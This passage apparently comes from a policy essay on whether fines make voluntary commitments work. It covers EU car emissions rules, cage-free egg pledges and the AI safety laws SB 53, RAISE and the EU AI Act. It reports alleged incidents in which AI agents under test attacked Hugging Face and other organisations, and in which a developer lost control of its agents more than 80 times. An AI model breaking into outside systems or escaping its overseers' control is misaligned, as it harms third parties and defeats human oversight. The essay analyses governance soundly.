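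The result for transparency fits the model, though it seems to conflict with the case for monitoring. The expected loss from a miss is *p* × *L*, so raising *p* doesn't increase it if *L* is zero. Penalties may work better on companies than on countries, since a government can collect a fine from a company through its own courts.

### Carmakers and cage-free eggs

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 185 in 1995. The promise helped the industry avoid a law. As with the cocoa target, no company had its own share to deliver, so a maker of heavy cars could leave the cuts to makers of small ones. New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged about 154 grams, so carmakers had achieved roughly two-thirds of the promised cut.

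The EU responded in 2009 with a law that set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in by 2015. Each manufacturer got its own limit based on the weight of its cars. The fine rose to €95 per car for each gram over the limit. At that rate, a manufacturer that sold a million cars averaging 5 grams over its limit would owe €475 million.

By 2015 the average was about 120 grams. It had fallen by almost 5 grams a year since 2008, twice as fast as under the voluntary promise. But these figures come from laboratory tests, and manufacturers had learned to do well on them. Around 2001, emissions on the road were less than 10 percent higher than in the official test, but by 2015 the gap was about 40 percent. Official emissions fell by about 30 percent over that period, while emissions on the road fell by only about 10 percent. Fuel prices and taxes also changed, so we can't credit the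 law with all of the reduction on the road. The penalty was large enough to make companies meet the target, but they did so partly by gaming the test.

Campaigners have enforced promises without fines. From about 2015, animal welfare groups persuaded hundreds of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The groups keep lists of companies and deadlines, ask for progress reports, and organise protests and advertisements against companies that fall behind. Unlike the carmakers, each food company made its own promise, so campaigners know which companies to blame.

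The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, tracks the pledges and reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89 percent of those due by the end of 2023. McDonald's finished the change in its American restaurants about two years ahead of its 2025 deadline.

The 89 percent rate excludes pledges not yet due, including many of the largest American ones, which had 2025 deadlines. Several big American grocers had already indicated they would miss theirs, and only about 40 percent of American laying hens were cage-free in 2024. The rate also counts a small restaurant chain the same as a national supermarket, and it relies heavily on companies' reports of their own purchases. Some of the changes would have happened without the pledges, because California and several other states ban the sale of eggs from caged hens.

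Even so, the rate is far higher than the 61 percent of companies that reported meeting their emissions targets for 2020. A cage-free pledge is easy to understand, and a company can pass some of the cost on to shoppers. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project track AI promises in a similar way, but they would struggle to organise a protest over a missing risk assessment.

### Three laws that give frameworks legal force

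California, New York and the European Union have turned some of the AI industry's voluntary commitments into legal requirements. California did so through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York through the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed at signing | EU AI Act |
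|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers of the most advanced models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the riskiest, normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
| What is a breach | Failing to publish a framework, report a serious incident or follow the framework, or making false statements about risk or compliance | Failing to file required reports, or making false statements | Failing to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents or secure the model |
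| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

Under SB 53's penalty clause, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer is liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This is the most important part of the law for voluntary commitments, because it makes it illegal for a company to break rules that it still mostly writes itself. According to the National Law Review, developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months,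 large developers must send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally.

In the EU, the AI Act sets general duties, and its code of practice explains how a company can fulfil them, including by writing a safety framework and following it. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this by other means. A company that breaks the code can be fined only if it has also broken the Act.

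A fine of 3 percent of yearly sales would be $600 million for a company that sells $20 billion a year. Even a 10 percent chance of that fine is an expected loss of $60 million, enough to make the company in the earlier example spend the $40 million needed to meet its target. Under SB 53, the same company would have to commit at least 40 separate violations, all certain to be detected and fined the maximum, before the fines matched that cost.

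### The first alleged breaches

OpenAI is the first test of what happens when a company appears to break a framework that has legal force. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had committed to assess each new model and assign it one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 it released in June, the full model it released in July, or GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

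OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers without publishing them. Still, outsiders could find this apparent miss by comparing two public documents, which is rarely possible with safety promises.

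The highest possible fine is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does. The larger fine is 0.04 percent of the $30 billion in new funding that OpenAI was reportedly seeking that month (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The damage to OpenAI's reputation from being found in breach of a safety law might hurt it more than the fine.

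A much more serious incident seems to have fallen outside the law. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without triggering any of SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This is probably because the models were being tested and nobody was hurt. The law's critical incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceptively bypass their developer's controls outside of testing, according to *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025).

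OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed that developers monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

European regulators can impose larger fines but had not done so by early December 2026. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after models from both companies attacked outside organisations during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these tests. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could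 still count as failures to assess risk.

### When a promise becomes a false statement

Consumer-protection law can apply to promises that no AI law covers. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

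The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while it was failing to follow its own policies. It says that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

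Laws against misleading statements are easier to apply to a company's descriptions of what it does than to its promises. If a company says it monitors every test when it doesn't, the statement is false when made. But a company that promises to monitor every test from next year, and then fails to, may have meant the promise when it made it. A plaintiff would usually have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept implying it was doing so after it had stopped or failed to start.

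Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can also exceed those in SB 53. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could reach SB 53's $1 million limit for a single violation. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, but judges have wide discretion in how they count violations and usually impose far less than the maximum.

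Private groups can also try to use the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private groups can't sue under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for a group worried about future catastrophes.

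A promise can also become binding through an agreement with a regulator. OpenAI needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for its 2025 restructuring, so he could ask for commitments that he had no general power to impose. OpenAI signed an agreement with him that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

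### Whether penalties weaken promises

Critics of penalties object that companies will respond by promising less, hiding their misses or deleting their targets. The model and some real cases support part of this objection. In the model, a higher *L* makes saying nothing more attractive.

In 2002, California's highest court let an activist sue Nike under the Unfair Competition Law over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report. It settled the case in 2003 and published a report in 2005 that included a list of its factories. The threat of liability made Nike quieter for only a few years, and it may also have made the company more careful about what it claimed.

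The campaigners' lawsuit against the AI companies could have a similar effect. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. These include Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that it should publish fewer warnings, which would leave the public less informed and no safer.

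Companies can limit their exposure under SB 53 by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet their legal duties, which may mean they can't be fined for breaking their more ambitious voluntary policies. Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, although it gave other reasons and the timing could be a coincidence.

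However, OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which the company tracks in its voluntary framework. The EU's code of practice specifies those risks, so a company that follows the code can't leave them out. The carmakers couldn't weaken their target after 2009 either, because the EU had set it. Companies promise less mainly when the law punishes broken promises but lets them decide what to promise.

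Fewer promises are not always worse. If the repressive governments had not joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, other countries would have seen their intentions more clearly.

**Hiding misses.** The evidence favours the critics. Williams and Freund described an incentive in Anthropic's old policy not to declare a crossed threshold, and a fine would add to that incentive. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. However, OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, though no law required it to, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long.

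A law's fines affect whether a company saves money by lying about a violation. Under SB 53, a company that admits breaking its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million. If it falsely claims to have complied and is found out, it risks up to another $1 million for the false statement. With both fines at the maximum, lying is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. If the maximum fine for a false statement were $9 million, the threshold would fall to 10 percent.

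Employees can make it more likely that a missed target is discovered. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report violations and dangers internally, and it protects whistleblowers from retaliation (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*). But whistleblowers who sue can win only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight, so an employee who loses a valuable job for speaking up may not recover the lost pay.

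A larger share of emissions targets disappeared in countries with environmental disclosure laws, as the critics can point out. Under SB 53, a large developer may still weaken its rules, but it's harder to do so quietly, because the developer must publish any materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

These cases are too few to measure how strongly penalties discourage promises. But they suggest that a law discourages promises less if it sets minimum requirements for what they contain, requires companies to explain changes, and punishes concealment more heavily than an admitted miss.

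### Which duties suit penalties

A fine works best when the company controls the result, outsiders can tell whether it complied, and the fine costs more than complying. All three conditions hold for publishing a document, but usually none holds for reaching a research goal.

| Duty | Does a fine suit it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or risk report by a set date | Yes | It is cheap, and anyone can check |
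| Report a serious incident within 15 days | Yes, if the fine is for silence rather than for the incident | Otherwise the company has a reason to keep quiet |
| Describe safeguards truthfully | Yes | The company knows the facts |
| Follow its own testing procedure | Yes, if the law sets minimum contents | Otherwise the company can write a weaker procedure |
| Declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold | Poorly | The evidence is often ambiguous, and a fine rewards the more convenient reading |
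| Achieve a research goal, such as automated investigation of attacks | No | The company would choose easier goals |

Penalties for missed targets could discourage companies from announcing ambitious ones. Anthropic met the red-teaming goal in its roadmap despite its early doubts. If it had faced a fine for missing that goal, its lawyers would probably have advised it to promise something easier or to keep the goal private. A regulator could instead require Anthropic to report on each goal by its deadline, and fine it only for failing to report or for reporting falsely.

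A pause commitment is harder to classify because the company controls whether it pauses but usually also decides whether the conditions for a pause have arisen. Delaying a major model can cost far more than SB 53's maximum fine, so a company under commercial pressure could treat the fine as a minor expense. The EU's 3 percent fine might change its decision. But a fine that large would also give the company a strong reason to conclude that its model was safe, so someone else would have to judge whether it was.
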